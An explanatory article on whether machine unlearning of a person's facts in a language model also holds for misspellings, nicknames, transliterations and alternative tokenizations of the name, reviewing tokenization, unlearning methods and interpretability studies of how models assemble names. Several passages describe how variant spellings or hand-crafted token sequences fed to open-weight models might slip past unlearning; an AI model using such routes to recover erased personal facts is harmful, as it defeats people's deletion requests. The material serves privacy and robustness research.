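# Misspellings, nicknames and tokenization variants of a person's name after unlearning

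## What can vary in a person's name, and what does the model see?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer gives chosen information, without retraining it from scratch. In a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that information may be the facts about one person. Developers usually train the model to forget using documents that write the person's name in one way, called the canonical spelling. Users, however, may misspell the name, leave out capitals, use a nickname or write it in another alphabet. A name variant is any written form of the name other than the canonical spelling, and carry-over is the extent to which the forgetting also holds for variants.

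Suppose a man named Jorge Delgado asks a company to stop its chatbot from giving out facts about him. Engineers collect pages about "Jorge Delgado" and use them to train the model until it stops giving those facts. When they test it with the question "Where was Jorge Delgado born?", it no longer names the town. Later, somebody types "where was jorge delgdo born". The engineers can't tell from their test how the model will answer, because they tested only the spelling they had trained on.

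European regulators first met this problem with search engines. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people can, under certain conditions, require a search engine to remove links from the results of a search on their name. The judges did not specify what counts as a name. In the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on the Implementation of the Court of Justice* (2014), the EU's data-protection authorities set out how they would apply the ruling and extended the right to "possible different versions of the name, including also family names or different spellings". The guidelines are about search results, but a person who asks for deletion from a language model will probably also expect it to cover different versions of their name.

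A search engine can meet that expectation by keeping a list of spellings and withholding the links when a query matches one. Unlearning changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and these contain no list of names that an engineer could extend. How much a change to the weights affects each spelling depends on how the network processes that spelling, starting with how the name is split into pieces.

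### From letters to tokens

A separate program, the tokenizer, prepares text for a language model. It cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. The model receives only these numbers. In the tokenizer of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, "the" is token 1169, "t" is 83 and "he" is 258 (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*). A model that receives 1169 has no direct access to the word's first letter.

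Byte-pair encoding is the most common way to build a tokenizer. *Between words and characters* (2021), a history of tokenization, traces it to a compression algorithm that Gage named in 1994 and Sennrich and colleagues adapted to machine translation in 2016. According to Vieira and colleagues, the models that use byte-pair encoding include OpenAI's from GPT-2 to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 1 to 3 and Google's Gemma.

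To learn a vocabulary, the algorithm splits a large body of text into single characters (or bytes, the units in which computers store characters) and counts all adjacent pairs. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token, records the merge, and repeats the count until the vocabulary reaches the intended size. To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits it into single characters and then "applies each of the learned merge operations in order" (*What changes when you randomly choose BPE merge operations?*, 2023). The same text therefore always gives the same tokens. Because the algorithm merges frequent pairs first, a common first name tends to end up as one token and a rare surname as several.

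Inside the network, each token number selects a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers that the model learned for that token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a small Llama model. Each layer adds two terms to it. Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Tokens Remember*, write the step as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l),

where h(l) is the hidden vector at one token position after layer l. The term a(l) comes from attention, which carries information over from earlier positions in the text. The term m(l) comes from a feed-forward block, which works on that position alone. Two spellings with different tokens start from different vectors. If the model treats them as the same person, the layers have to bring that about, beginning with the early ones, which combine the pieces of a word (detokenization).

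### One surname, cut thirteen ways

A toy tokenizer shows how much a small spelling change can alter a name's tokens. Its vocabulary contains all single letters plus the results of six merges, learned in this order: a+d, ad+o, e+l, D+el, g+ado, Del+gado. The table shows how it splits three spellings, with a space between tokens.

| Merge | "Delgado" | "delgado" | "Delgdo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | D e l g a d o | d e l g a d o | D e l g d o |
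| 1. a+d | D e l g ad o | d e l g ad o | no change |
| 2. ad+o | D e l g ado | d e l g ado | no change |
| 3. e+l | D el g ado | d el g ado | D el g d o |
| 4. D+el | Del g ado | no change | Del g d o |
| 5. g+ado | Del gado | d el gado | no change |
| 6. Del+gado | Delgado | no change | no change |

"Delgado" becomes one token. The lower-case "delgado" becomes three, d|el|gado, and the typo "Delgdo" becomes four, Del|g|d|o. Neither variant shares a token with "Delgado", although a reader would hardly notice the difference.

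This happens because later merges need the products of earlier ones. The lowercase d prevents merge 4, so merge 6 has no "Del" to use. The missing a prevents merge 1, and therefore merges 2, 5 and 6. Which parts of the name survive depends on where the error falls in this chain. "Delgadoo" goes through all six merges and becomes Delgado|o, which keeps the original token. "DELGADO", which readers would take for the same name, goes through none of them and becomes seven single letters.

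A string's canonical tokenization is the token sequence that the tokenizer outputs for it. Every string has exactly one, even if it is misspelled. For example, the canonical tokenization of "Delgdo" is Del|g|d|o. The vocabulary usually allows other token sequences that spell the same string, called alternative tokenizations ("non-canonical" in much of the literature). Del|gado and D|e|l|g|ado are alternative tokenizations of "Delgado".

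The vocabulary determines how many valid tokenizations a name has. In "Delgado", the letters "Del" can be tokenized in three ways (Del, D|el and D|e|l) and the letters "gado" in four (gado, g|ado, g|ad|o and g|a|d|o). Any of the three can be combined with any of the four, which gives 3 × 4 = 12 tokenizations. The only token that spans both parts is Delgado itself, which adds one more. So "Delgado" has 13 valid tokenizations, one canonical and 12 alternative.

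The tokenizations of longer strings can be counted with a diagram. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) draw each position in the string as a node and each possible token as an arrow from its start position to its end position, so every path through the diagram is one tokenization. The number of paths to a position is the sum of the numbers of paths to all the positions with an arrow leading to it. For "Delgado", the counts after each letter are 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 6 and 13.

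With any vocabulary of this kind, a word of n letters has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ tokenizations, because each of the n−1 gaps between letters is either cut or not. For seven letters the maximum is 64, but a word reaches it only if every run of letters inside it is a token, which is why "Delgado" has only 13. Geh and colleagues report 52 tokenizations of the word "Tokens" in Llama 2, more than the 32 that six letters allow. This is probably because the Llama 2 tokenizer puts a mark for a space in front of the word, which makes seven symbols. The number of tokenizations grows steeply with length, and Geh and colleagues put the abstract of their paper at more than 10²⁶⁷.

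Nobody can run a model on all of these, so experimenters draw a sample, and the sampling method affects their results. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) describes sampling uniformly from all tokenizations, which favours heavy fragmentation. Of the 12 alternatives for "Delgado", only Del|gado has as few as two tokens, and the average is 4.5. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, sample only tokenizations that split the canonical tokens further. This makes no difference for "Delgado", but it does for other words. GPT-2's canonical tokenization of "Thing" is T|hing, even though "Th" is in the vocabulary, because byte-pair encoding applies its merges in order and does not look for the longest match. The alternative Th|ing moves the boundary without adding one, so a sample restricted to finer splits would never include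 it.

A token sequence is canonical if turning it back into text and running the tokenizer on that text gives the same tokens. Vieira and colleagues use this test to point out that a non-canonical sequence can never occur in the training data, since all training text goes through the tokenizer. (The exception is a model whose developers skipped merges at random during training, which is called BPE-dropout.) The same holds for the documents engineers use to train the forgetting. If those documents contain "Delgado", the toy model never receives Del|gado during unlearning.

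### Four ways for a name to vary

Name variants keep different amounts of the written name, which determines what a model would need to connect them with the person.

The mildest changes are typing errors, missing capitals and missing accents, which affect a few letters and are common. According to Google, one in ten search queries is misspelled. The Independent's *Brotney or Buttney?* lists misspellings people typed when searching for the singer Britney Spears, including "Brutney", "Brtitney" and "Grittney", each entered by at least two people. Microsoft, describing a contest for spelling-correction software, gave the example "briteny spears", which swaps two letters and drops both capitals. Real queries often mix changes like this, but an experiment has to separate them to find out which one matters.

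Courts and regulators have disagreed about whether organisations must spell people's names with the correct accents. The Brussels Court of Appeal held in October 2019 that banks must do so for their clients, according to CEE Legal Matters' *(Non)Use of Diacritics and Right to Correction of Incorrect Personal Data*. Ireland's Data Protection Commission reports in *Case Studies Accuracy* that it accepted a healthcare group's storing a patient's name without its síneadh fada, the accent of written Irish, in part because the group identified patients by number and not by name alone. A language model has no patient number, only the name and the words around it. An accent also changes the bytes that a byte-level tokenizer reads. In the usual encoding, "e" takes one byte and "é" takes two, neither of which matches the byte for "e".

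Transliteration, the rewriting of a name in another script, can change every byte of the name. The name of the former Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi is القذافي in Arabic, which shares no byte with any spelling in Latin letters. It also has many Latin spellings, and TIME's *How Do You Spell 'Gaddafi?'* notes that ABC News listed 112 of them in 2009. Standard transliteration would give "Qadhafi", but Libyans pronounce the first letter like a g, so "Gaddafi" became the most frequent form. Gaddafi himself signed a letter to American schoolchildren in 1986 as "Moammar El-Gadhafi", and the Associated Press reported it under a headline with "Khadafy". Transliteration can thus change a name's script and also give it multiple spellings in the new script that differ by several letters.

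Nicknames and fuller or shorter names replace, add or drop whole words. In *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for aliases of real people, including the Uruguayan president José Batlle y Ordóñez, also known as Pepe Batlle. "Pepe" is a customary Spanish nickname for José, but correcting the spelling doesn't turn one into the other, so a model can connect them only if it has learned the connection from text. The short form also drops the second surname, which makes it less precise, since other members of the Batlle family were presidents of Uruguay as well. Unlearning that covered every "Batlle" would damage the model's knowledge about them.

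Finally, the token boundaries can change while the letters stay the same. Llama 2's tokenizer encodes "Tokens" as Tok|ens, but Tok|en|s spells the same word. For a person's name, Baser and colleagues use the phrase "The phone number of John Doe is" and show an alternative tokenization with a boundary in the middle of "John". Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, mention that the Llama 2 tokenizer has two forms for "Harry", depending on whether a space comes before it. This is a different kind of variation, because "Harry" with the space and "Harry" without it are different strings, and each form is the canonical tokenization of its own string.

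A user who types into a chat window can produce every variant except an alternative tokenization of the same text, because the service runs its own tokenizer on whatever is typed. Someone who runs a model with public weights on their own computer can feed in any sequence of tokens. Baser and colleagues are concerned with this second case, because a developer that has released the weights can no longer make users keep to the canonical tokenization.

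Models also produce alternative tokenizations in their own text, without any attacker. Geh and colleagues found that longer generated texts are more likely to contain one, mostly in code and in languages other than English. For the rare word "Hypnopaturist", the language model Gemma gives 99.48 per cent of the probability to Hyp|no|patu|rist and only 0.04 per cent to the canonical tokenization, Hyp|nop|atu|rist. An unusual surname might well behave the same way, though their examples are ordinary words, not names.

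A typo nearly always changes a name's tokens as well as its letters. If a model that has "forgotten" Delgado still answers a question about "Delgdo", the cause may be the missing letter, the way the name is now split into tokens, or both. Splitting the correctly spelled name into different tokens keeps the letters fixed, so it shows the effect of the split alone.

### How the unlearning methods work

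Several families of methods exist, and they take hold of the model at different points.

Gradient ascent is the oldest and crudest of the unlearning methods. Normal training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the token that actually comes next. Gradient ascent instead raises the loss on the documents to forget. But most words in a document have nothing to do with the person. Eldan and Russinovich give the example of a character who says "Hello. My name is Harry." Punishing the model for predicting "Harry" there teaches it to misuse the phrase "my name is". In tests by Liu and colleagues, models often produced gibberish after gradient ascent. Negative preference optimization (NPO) modifies gradient ascent to use a bounded loss, so that training cannot push on without limit and the model is less likely to break down.

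Training on replaced names gives the model something else to predict. Eldan and Russinovich devised this method to remove the Harry Potter books from Llama 2. They rewrote passages with neutral substitutes ("Jon" for "Harry", "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts"), recorded what the original model predicted at each point in the rewritten text, and trained the model to make those predictions on the original text. Liu and colleagues applied the idea to real people. For the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, they substituted a little-known or invented name such as Paul Marston, averaged the predictions over 20 such names, and changed the substitute back to "Wattenbach" wherever it appeared in the predictions. Tokenization already complicates training of this kind, because a name and its substitute may have different numbers of tokens, and the programmer has to track which positions correspond.

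Representation redirection targets a model's hidden vectors rather than its output words. The best-known form is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Engineers pick a layer and train the model so that text about the unwanted subject produces vectors there that point in a fixed random direction. A second term in the loss keeps the vectors for other text close to their old values. When a question touches the subject, the later layers then receive little usable information.

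Locate-then-edit methods target individual facts, each treated as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Jorge Delgado, was born in, a certain town). Baser and colleagues describe two steps. The first finds the layers and the token position that carry the fact, typically the feed-forward blocks of a few middle layers at the tokens of the subject's name. The second changes only the weights of those blocks, using a formula that takes the hidden vector at the last token of the name as the key to the fact. Engineers compute this key from the canonical spelling in its canonical tokenization. In the toy example, the last token is Delgado for the canonical form, gado for the lower-case form and the single letter o for the typo.

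## How does a model turn the pieces of a name into one person?

The toy tokenizer splits "delgado" into d|el|gado, and none of these tokens refers to anybody on its own. To answer a question about Jorge Delgado, the model has to combine them. Attention never carries information from later tokens to earlier ones, so only the position of gado, the last of the three, can draw on the whole name.

Detokenization therefore usually produces its combined vector at the last token. For a name, this vector is the entity representation, from which later layers retrieve facts about the person. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that it makes sense for this to happen at the end of the name. A model that has received only "Space" can't yet add facts about Seattle, because the next word might be "Needle", "Jam" or "Station".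 Similarly, "Jorge" could refer to many people until the surname appears. There are exceptions, such as the Eiffel Tower, which the tokens The|E|iff may be enough to identify.

Researchers have tested some parts of this account on the names of people, places and works, and other parts only on ordinary English words.

### Where the facts gather

The term goes back to *Softmax Linear Units*, a 2022 paper by Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They looked for single neurons, the units of a feed-forward block, whose activity they could explain. In early layers they found many that respond to words split into several tokens, such as one that fires at the "ing" of Trend|ing. According to Feucht and colleagues, some of these early neurons fired on the last tokens of famous people's names. The Anthropic team only observed the neurons and did not test the effect of removing them.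 They also used models they had built to be easier to interpret, and called their picture of the layers "very preliminary".

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, went further and intervened in the computation. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right continuation is "Seattle", and ran each prompt in three ways:

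1. They ran it normally and recorded the hidden vector at every position and layer.
2. They added random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, so that the model usually lost the answer.
3. They repeated the noisy run but put back one of the recorded vectors, at one position and one layer.

The indirect effect (IE) of that one vector is

IE = P(answer | noise, one vector restored) − P(answer | noise).

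Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the single vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the feed-forward blocks' contribution at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Locate-then-edit methods rely on this result. To compute the key for a subject, Meng and colleagues feed the model short random texts that end with the subject's name, then average the vectors at the name's last token. Averaging makes the key depend less on the words before the name, but doesn't reduce its dependence on the name's spelling.

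*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which repeats the tracing in the model GPT-J, reports that attention does have a strong effect at the last token of a name, but earlier, in the very first layers. It explains this as the model "recognizing and chunking" the subject's name. Freezing attention in its noisy state hardly changed the results for the recall of the fact itself, which again suggests that the feed-forward blocks supply the facts.

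*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines what the vector at the last token contains by finding the 50 vocabulary tokens that best match it. The paper defines the attributes rate as the share of these tokens that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Joe Montana", the best matches in GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback".

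The tokens of a name initially contain little information about the person. "Pietro Mennea", the name of an Italian sprinter, enters the model as Piet|ro|Men|nea. When Geva and colleagues averaged the starting vectors of a subject's tokens, the attributes rate was 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 XL and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J. At the subject's last token, it rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward blocks at that position cut the rate by about 88 per cent, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30 per cent. Translating the vectors into tokens is only approximate, especially in early layers, but the evidence from the interventions agrees with the tracing by Meng and colleagues.

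In the upper layers, attention then moves the requested fact from the name to the last token of the question. Geva and colleagues detected an attention layer writing the correct answer there in 68.2 per cent of queries. This fell to 44.4 per cent when they let that final position attend only to itself and the last token of the subject. The last token of the name is therefore the main source of the answer but not the only one, so changing the vector at that token alone might leave some recall intact.

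### Joining a first name and a surname

These experiments tested facts about buildings, companies and films as well as people. In a 2023 study of people only, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave Pythia 2.8B, an open model, the names of 1,500 athletes and had it predict whether each played baseball, basketball or American football. One token of a name is rarely enough to identify the sport, because many athletes share a first name or part of a surname, so the model has to use the tokens in combination.

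The team found that attention in layers 0 and 1, the first two layers, copies the tokens of the name to its last position. The result is a kind of list of the name's parts, from which a simple classifier can't yet read the sport well. The feed-forward blocks of layers 2 to 6 turn this list into a representation of the athlete, and by layer 6 the classifier reads the sport correctly in about 90 per cent of cases. Switching off attention from layer 2 onwards only slightly impaired this lookup. The sport was still fairly easy to read from the vector at the last token when the model received only a start marker and the name, so the lookup didn't depend on the question.

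For athletes whose first name and surname are one token each, the team could replace the copying stage with a plain sum, at a modest cost in accuracy:

input to the lookup ≈ f(first name) + g(surname) + constant.

Here f and g are fixed tables with one vector for every token in the vocabulary. They use different parts of the vector space, so "Duncan" as a first name gives a different vector from "Duncan" as a surname. If other names work the same way, a nickname changes only one term of the sum. The lookup would then reach the same person only if the feed-forward blocks had learned to map the sums for both names to him.

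The team selected the athletes behind these numbers from several thousand, keeping those for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50 per cent. They point out that this may include some lucky guesses. It also restricts the result to people about whom the model reliably recalls facts.

How does attention find the first name that belongs to a surname? Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, answered this for the smallest GPT-2 without running the model at all. They split the attention score between two tokens in the first layer into terms that depend on the tokens, on their positions, or on both. The term that depends only on the tokens is, apart from scaling,

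e(i) W e(j)ᵀ,

where e(i) is the starting vector of the current token, e(j) that of an earlier token, and W a matrix that belongs to one attention head, one of the twelve units that compute attention in parallel. With "Jackson" as the current token, Kamoda and colleagues ranked all 50,257 vocabulary tokens by this score. In head 7 the top three were "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", each with a space before it, followed by "Michael" and "Peter" without the space. The same layer joins pieces of words. For the token "tarian", head 4 gives the highest score to "Liber".

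High scores in head 7 also predict which token pairs are frequent in web text, with an AUROC of 0.88. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The terms that depend on position add a preference for nearby tokens, so the combined score favours tokens that are both nearby and related. The analysis covers one layer of a small, old model, and many newer models lack the components needed for the full split. Still, it shows that the high score between "Jackson" and "Michael" is specific to those tokens, so a misspelled surname that the tokenizer cuts into other pieces starts with different scores.

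In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) proposed that all language models process text in four stages, starting with detokenization. They deleted single layers from Pythia and GPT-2 models, or swapped neighbouring ones. Deleting a middle layer usually did little damage, but deleting the first layer was catastrophic, as expected if all later layers depend on it. Attention to the previous five tokens was also strongest in early layers. However, they rely on earlier literature for the claim that models join first and last names, so their work adds little evidence about names. They also warn that the stages have fuzzy boundaries and that several can run at once.

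### What remains of the spelling

Feucht and colleagues tested whether the hidden vector at a name's last token also contains the name's other tokens in Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the vector at one position which token is there and which tokens come just before it. At most positions the probes did this well in early layers. At the last token of a subject such as "Star Wars", their accuracy fell sharply within the first layers, both for the earlier tokens and for the last token itself, which Feucht and colleagues call token erasure. They found no such drop at "Star", which is not the name's last token.

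One interpretation of the erasure is that it is a trace of the model replacing separate tokens with one unit of meaning. The effect appeared for 5,063 subjects about which Llama 2 answered a factual question correctly, for named entities in Wikipedia articles, and for some 80,000 occurrences of multi-token words. This is one of the few experiments to compare names and words in the same models, and the results for the two were similar. However, the probes only measure which information is present, not what causes it to fade.

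Feucht and colleagues also turned the erasure effect into a score for any run of tokens and used it to search texts for units that the model might treat as words. In Llama 2, 44.9 per cent of the sequences this search recovered from Wikipedia were multi-token words or names, but it missed nearly all of the words and names in the text. Erasure is therefore clear on average but a poor guide to whether the model has recognised a particular name.

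Another way to examine the vector is to have the model write out the word it came from. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took the vector at the last token of a multi-token word in Llama 2-7B and inserted it into a prompt instructing the model to repeat a word. With vectors from the best layers, the model wrote the complete word in 64 per cent of cases. For 22.6 per cent of the words, it failed with the vectors from every layer, and Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may have no entry for these words in its "inner lexicon".

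*On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) reaches the more sceptical conclusion, from a similar test, that models do not generally store an entire name in the vector at its last token. "France", a single token, is much easier to recover from its vector than Mand|el|bro|t is from the vector at its final t. This challenges the common assumption that the last token contains everything about an entity. It does not show that the model fails to find facts about Mandelbrot, because that is a different task from recovering the spelling. In the experiment by Feucht and colleagues, the spelling faded at the last token even when the model answered correctly about the subject, so a vector can apparently lose much of a name's spelling and still lead to the right person.

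### Attention first, then the feed-forward blocks

Kaplan and colleagues also studied how models combine the tokens of ordinary words. In the first two or three layers, the last token of a two-token word attends to the token before it more strongly than a single-token word attends to the word before it. After that, the attention falls by up to 90 per cent. The whole word then appears in the output of the feed-forward blocks a few layers before it appears in the hidden vector, as if the blocks had retrieved it from memory and added it to the vector.

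To test whether these outputs matter, they split words such as "eating" into eat|ing and removed only the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word, about 5 per cent of the layers. The share of words they could identify from the hidden vector fell from 85 to 18 per cent. Removing the same number of random outputs had almost no effect. (They ran related tests on words with typos and on arbitrary splits.)

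Removing these outputs also made the model worse at recalling facts. Kaplan and colleagues split single-token country names in two and asked the model for the capitals. It answered correctly in 88 per cent of cases, against 95 per cent for unsplit names. Accuracy fell to 41 per cent when they removed the feed-forward outputs that matched the country's name, and to 74 per cent when they removed outputs at random. Part of the larger drop therefore came from disturbing the model at all, but most of it was specific to the name. The test used country names that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, not the names of people.

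In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) trace the two steps more closely. They take 8,933 English words that Llama 2-7B has as single tokens, split each into two shorter tokens, and use the whole word as the standard for judging the split one. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the hidden vectors of the two forms at the last token in layer 30 of 32. A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means that they have little in common.

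Some splits work much better than others, and Busigin and Pinter use this to separate the two components. They match a successful split with a failed one that shares a token:

- **Same ending.** The split po|or reaches a canonicity of 0.91 and err|or only 0.48. Both end in "or", so the difference must come from the first token, and only attention can bring that to the last position.
- **Same beginning.** The split fo|lder reaches 0.94 and fo|od only 0.51. Both begin with "fo", so attention has nearly the same information to pass on, and the difference must come from how the model processes the ending.

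They collected more than 6,000 pairs of each type and applied activation patching, which means copying the output of one component from one run into another. For example, they took the output of layer 1 attention at the last token of po|or, put it into the run on err|or, and let the rest of that run continue normally. Then they measured how close the final vector had come to that of "poor". In one set of averages, the similarity was 0.44 without the patch, 0.69 with it and 0.91 in the successful run. The patch had closed

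(0.69 − 0.44) / (0.91 − 0.44) = 53%

of the gap. No other single component in any layer had so large an effect in pairs with the same ending.

In pairs with the same beginning, the same patch closed only 1 per cent of the gap, because the attention outputs were already almost identical. Patching the feed-forward block of layer 1 in these pairs closed 53 per cent. This figure and the earlier one for attention come from different sets of pairs, so they are not shares of one total. Together they suggest that attention first delivers information about the earlier token, and the feed-forward block then combines it with the last token.

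Control experiments make other explanations less likely. Attention in layer 1 also passes information between separate words, but when Busigin and Pinter patched pairs like "the cat" and "a cat", the patch closed only 6.2 per cent of the gap, compared with 50.8 per cent for split words on the same measure. The patch also changed the model's predictions. In the failed splits, the most likely next token matched the one after the partner's whole word in 3.5 per cent of cases. This rose to 27.6 per cent after the attention patch, but only to 3.9 per cent after a patch from an unrelated word.

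Attention contributes only a small signal. Most of it comes from three heads, whose output points only weakly towards the vector of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. The feed-forward block contributes more to building that vector. When Busigin and Pinter multiplied the block's output by factors between 0 and 4, canonicity rose gradually from 0.78 at 0 to 0.95 at the normal strength of 1, then gradually declined.

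They take this as evidence against Kaplan and colleagues' view that the block looks up a stored word. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" and allow it to combine several vectors. It still matters for misspelled names, because a strict lookup would either find the person or not, whereas a gradual computation could produce a vector partway towards that person. Unlearning might then only partly affect the misspelled variant.

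### How many layers it takes

The model takes more layers to combine words with more tokens. In Llama 2-7B, the hidden vector at the last token closes 80 per cent of the gap by layer 2 for two-token words, layer 5 for three-token words and layer 6 for six-token words. The positions in between relay information about the first token. In five-token words, each does this during two or three layers, about one layer later than the position before it. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the vectors at all the middle positions with those from a failed run, canonicity fell by up to 9 per cent in three-token words and 21 per cent in five-token words.

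They repeated the experiments in twelve models from eight families and found attention followed by feed-forward composition in all of them. The depth at which this happened varied with the positional encoding, which is how a model represents the order of its tokens. Rotary encoding, used in six of the twelve models, gives attention direct access to the distance between two tokens. Learned absolute encoding adds a trained vector for each numbered position, and the model must work out distances from these vectors. ALiBi, used in BLOOM, lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. For five of the models, the table gives the first layer at which the vector at the last token closes at least 80 per cent of the gap.

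| Model | Positional encoding | Layers in total | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | rotary | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | learned absolute | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | learned absolute | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

For two-token words, GPT-J reaches 80 per cent at layer 1, while OPT-6.7B reaches it only at layer 10. The two models have a similar size and the same tokenizer, so neither explains the difference. GPT-J has rotary encoding, which Busigin and Pinter think lets a head pick out the preceding token in one step. They have not tested this, and a comparison of finished models can't rule out other differences between them as the cause.

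The layer at which a model assembles a name matters for methods that edit a fixed layer. Meng and colleagues found the strongest effect in GPT-2 XL at layer 15, but the same model does not mostly assemble a four-token word until layer 17. The comparison is rough, because one result concerns facts about subjects and the other concerns artificially split words. Still, it suggests that a variant with more tokens than the canonical spelling might be only partly assembled at the layer where an edit takes effect.

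### When the pieces don't combine

Detokenization often fails, even for common words. Busigin and Pinter sorted their split words by canonicity and checked whether the model's most likely next token was the same after the split form as after the whole word. It was the same in 78 per cent of cases in the top fifth and 24 per cent in the bottom fifth.

The model's predictions after the word "advanced" depend on where the word is split. After ad|vanced, the model predicts almost the same continuations as after the whole word, including "technology". After advance|d, which looks more natural to a reader, it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the d began "draft" or "diet". Other failures follow the same pattern. For example, the split med|ian has a canonicity of 0.92, but media|n has only 0.26, and its most likely continuation is "ation", as if the n began "nation".

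Busigin and Pinter picked these examples from the words with the largest difference between their best and worst split, so the examples are not typical. Four of the six failed splits they show end in a single letter. In the toy tokenizer, the misspelling "Delgdo" becomes Del|g|d|o, which also ends in a single letter. A lone o can begin many words, which may make it harder for the model to combine the pieces of a surname at that token, although nobody has measured this for names.

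A simple probe can distinguish successful splits from failed ones as early as layer 2 of Llama 2-7B, using the hidden vector there, with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in running text. A similar probe could in principle flag a name that the model has not assembled, but it would need a standard of success that does not depend on single-token words.

Canonicity has a similar limit. It measures how closely the split word matches the model's vector for the whole word, but a model might process a split word correctly through a different vector, so low canonicity makes a failure likely but doesn't prove it.

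### From English words to names

Busigin and Pinter's method requires a single-token form for comparison, so it can't be applied to names that the tokenizer always splits. They also lowercased all their words. They write that it is an open question whether the same mechanism assembles proper names, so extending their findings to "Jorge Delgado" is an inference.

It is reasonable to assume that models combine the tokens of a name much as they combine the tokens of a word. Token erasure looks the same for entities and multi-token words, and in GPT-2 a single attention head links both "Jackson" to "Michael" and "iens" to "sap", as in "sapiens". The timing is also similar. In the athlete experiment, Pythia 2.8B copied the name's tokens in layers 0 and 1 and identified the person in layers 2 to 6. For two-token words, Busigin and Pinter found that three other Pythia models closed 80 per cent of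 the gap by layer 3.

Unlike a split word, a full name also has no target, because the model never learned a single vector for the whole name. The feed-forward block of layer 1 was central for words in Llama 2-7B, but the corresponding block mattered little for athletes' names in Pythia 2.8B. That difference may come from the models rather than the names, since neither team tested both words and names in the same model.

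The greatest gap is that the experiments on names used people about whom the models had already learned facts, and the athletes were those whose sport the model predicted with confidence. Feucht and colleagues list the names of people who are not famous among the cases they did not study. A private person who asks for deletion may well fall into this group. Their name may have appeared in the training data only a few times, in one spelling, and the model may have memorised a sentence about them without forming a representation that other spellings could activate.

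## Do variants of a name reach the same representation in an ordinary model?

A name variant can reveal facts about a person only if the model connects it with that person. The misspelling "jorge delgdo" keeps most letters of the name, so the early layers may assemble an entity representation close to the one for "Jorge Delgado". For a nickname like "Pepe Batlle", the model must have learned from text that it refers to José Batlle y Ordóñez.

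Researchers have studied assembly and learned aliases in ordinary models, before any unlearning. The work on assembly mostly uses common words, while the work on aliases uses well-known people, places and organisations.

### Odd splits and typos in ordinary words

Kaplan and colleagues tested both unusual token splits and typos in Llama 2-7B. They took words that the tokenizer keeps whole, such as "cats", split each into two to five tokens, and kept the preceding 100 tokens of the original text as context. They compared the hidden vector at the last piece with the starting vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary. At layer 15, the closest match was the original word in more than 80 per cent of cases, and 93.2 per cent of the words matched in at least one layer.

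Each typo swapped two neighbouring letters, deleted a letter or inserted one. At the best layer, the closest match was the correctly spelled word in only about 40 per cent of cases, while 66 per cent of the words matched in at least one layer. The wrong letters probably account for much of the difference between the typos and the odd splits, but the comparison isn't exact, because the two could produce different numbers of tokens.

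Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, controlled for the number of tokens. They asked models to name the word that matched a dictionary definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". They kept only the definitions that a model answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important words, as in "a youneg swan". With one such typo, the Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters still answered 86 per cent correctly, compared with 93 per cent for the 9-billion model and 95 per cent for the 27-billion model.

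Each definition also had a control version with correct spelling but as many tokens as the misspelled one, for example y|oung to match you|neg. With its help, the team looked for neurons that respond to wrong letters and not just to extra tokens. They scored each neuron n by

Δ(n) = s(typo) − max[s(clean), s(split)],

where s is the neuron's average activity on each version of the text, and called the top 0.5 per cent "typo neurons". All models had many of these in their middle layers. Gemma 2 also had many in its earliest layers, and Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in their last ones.

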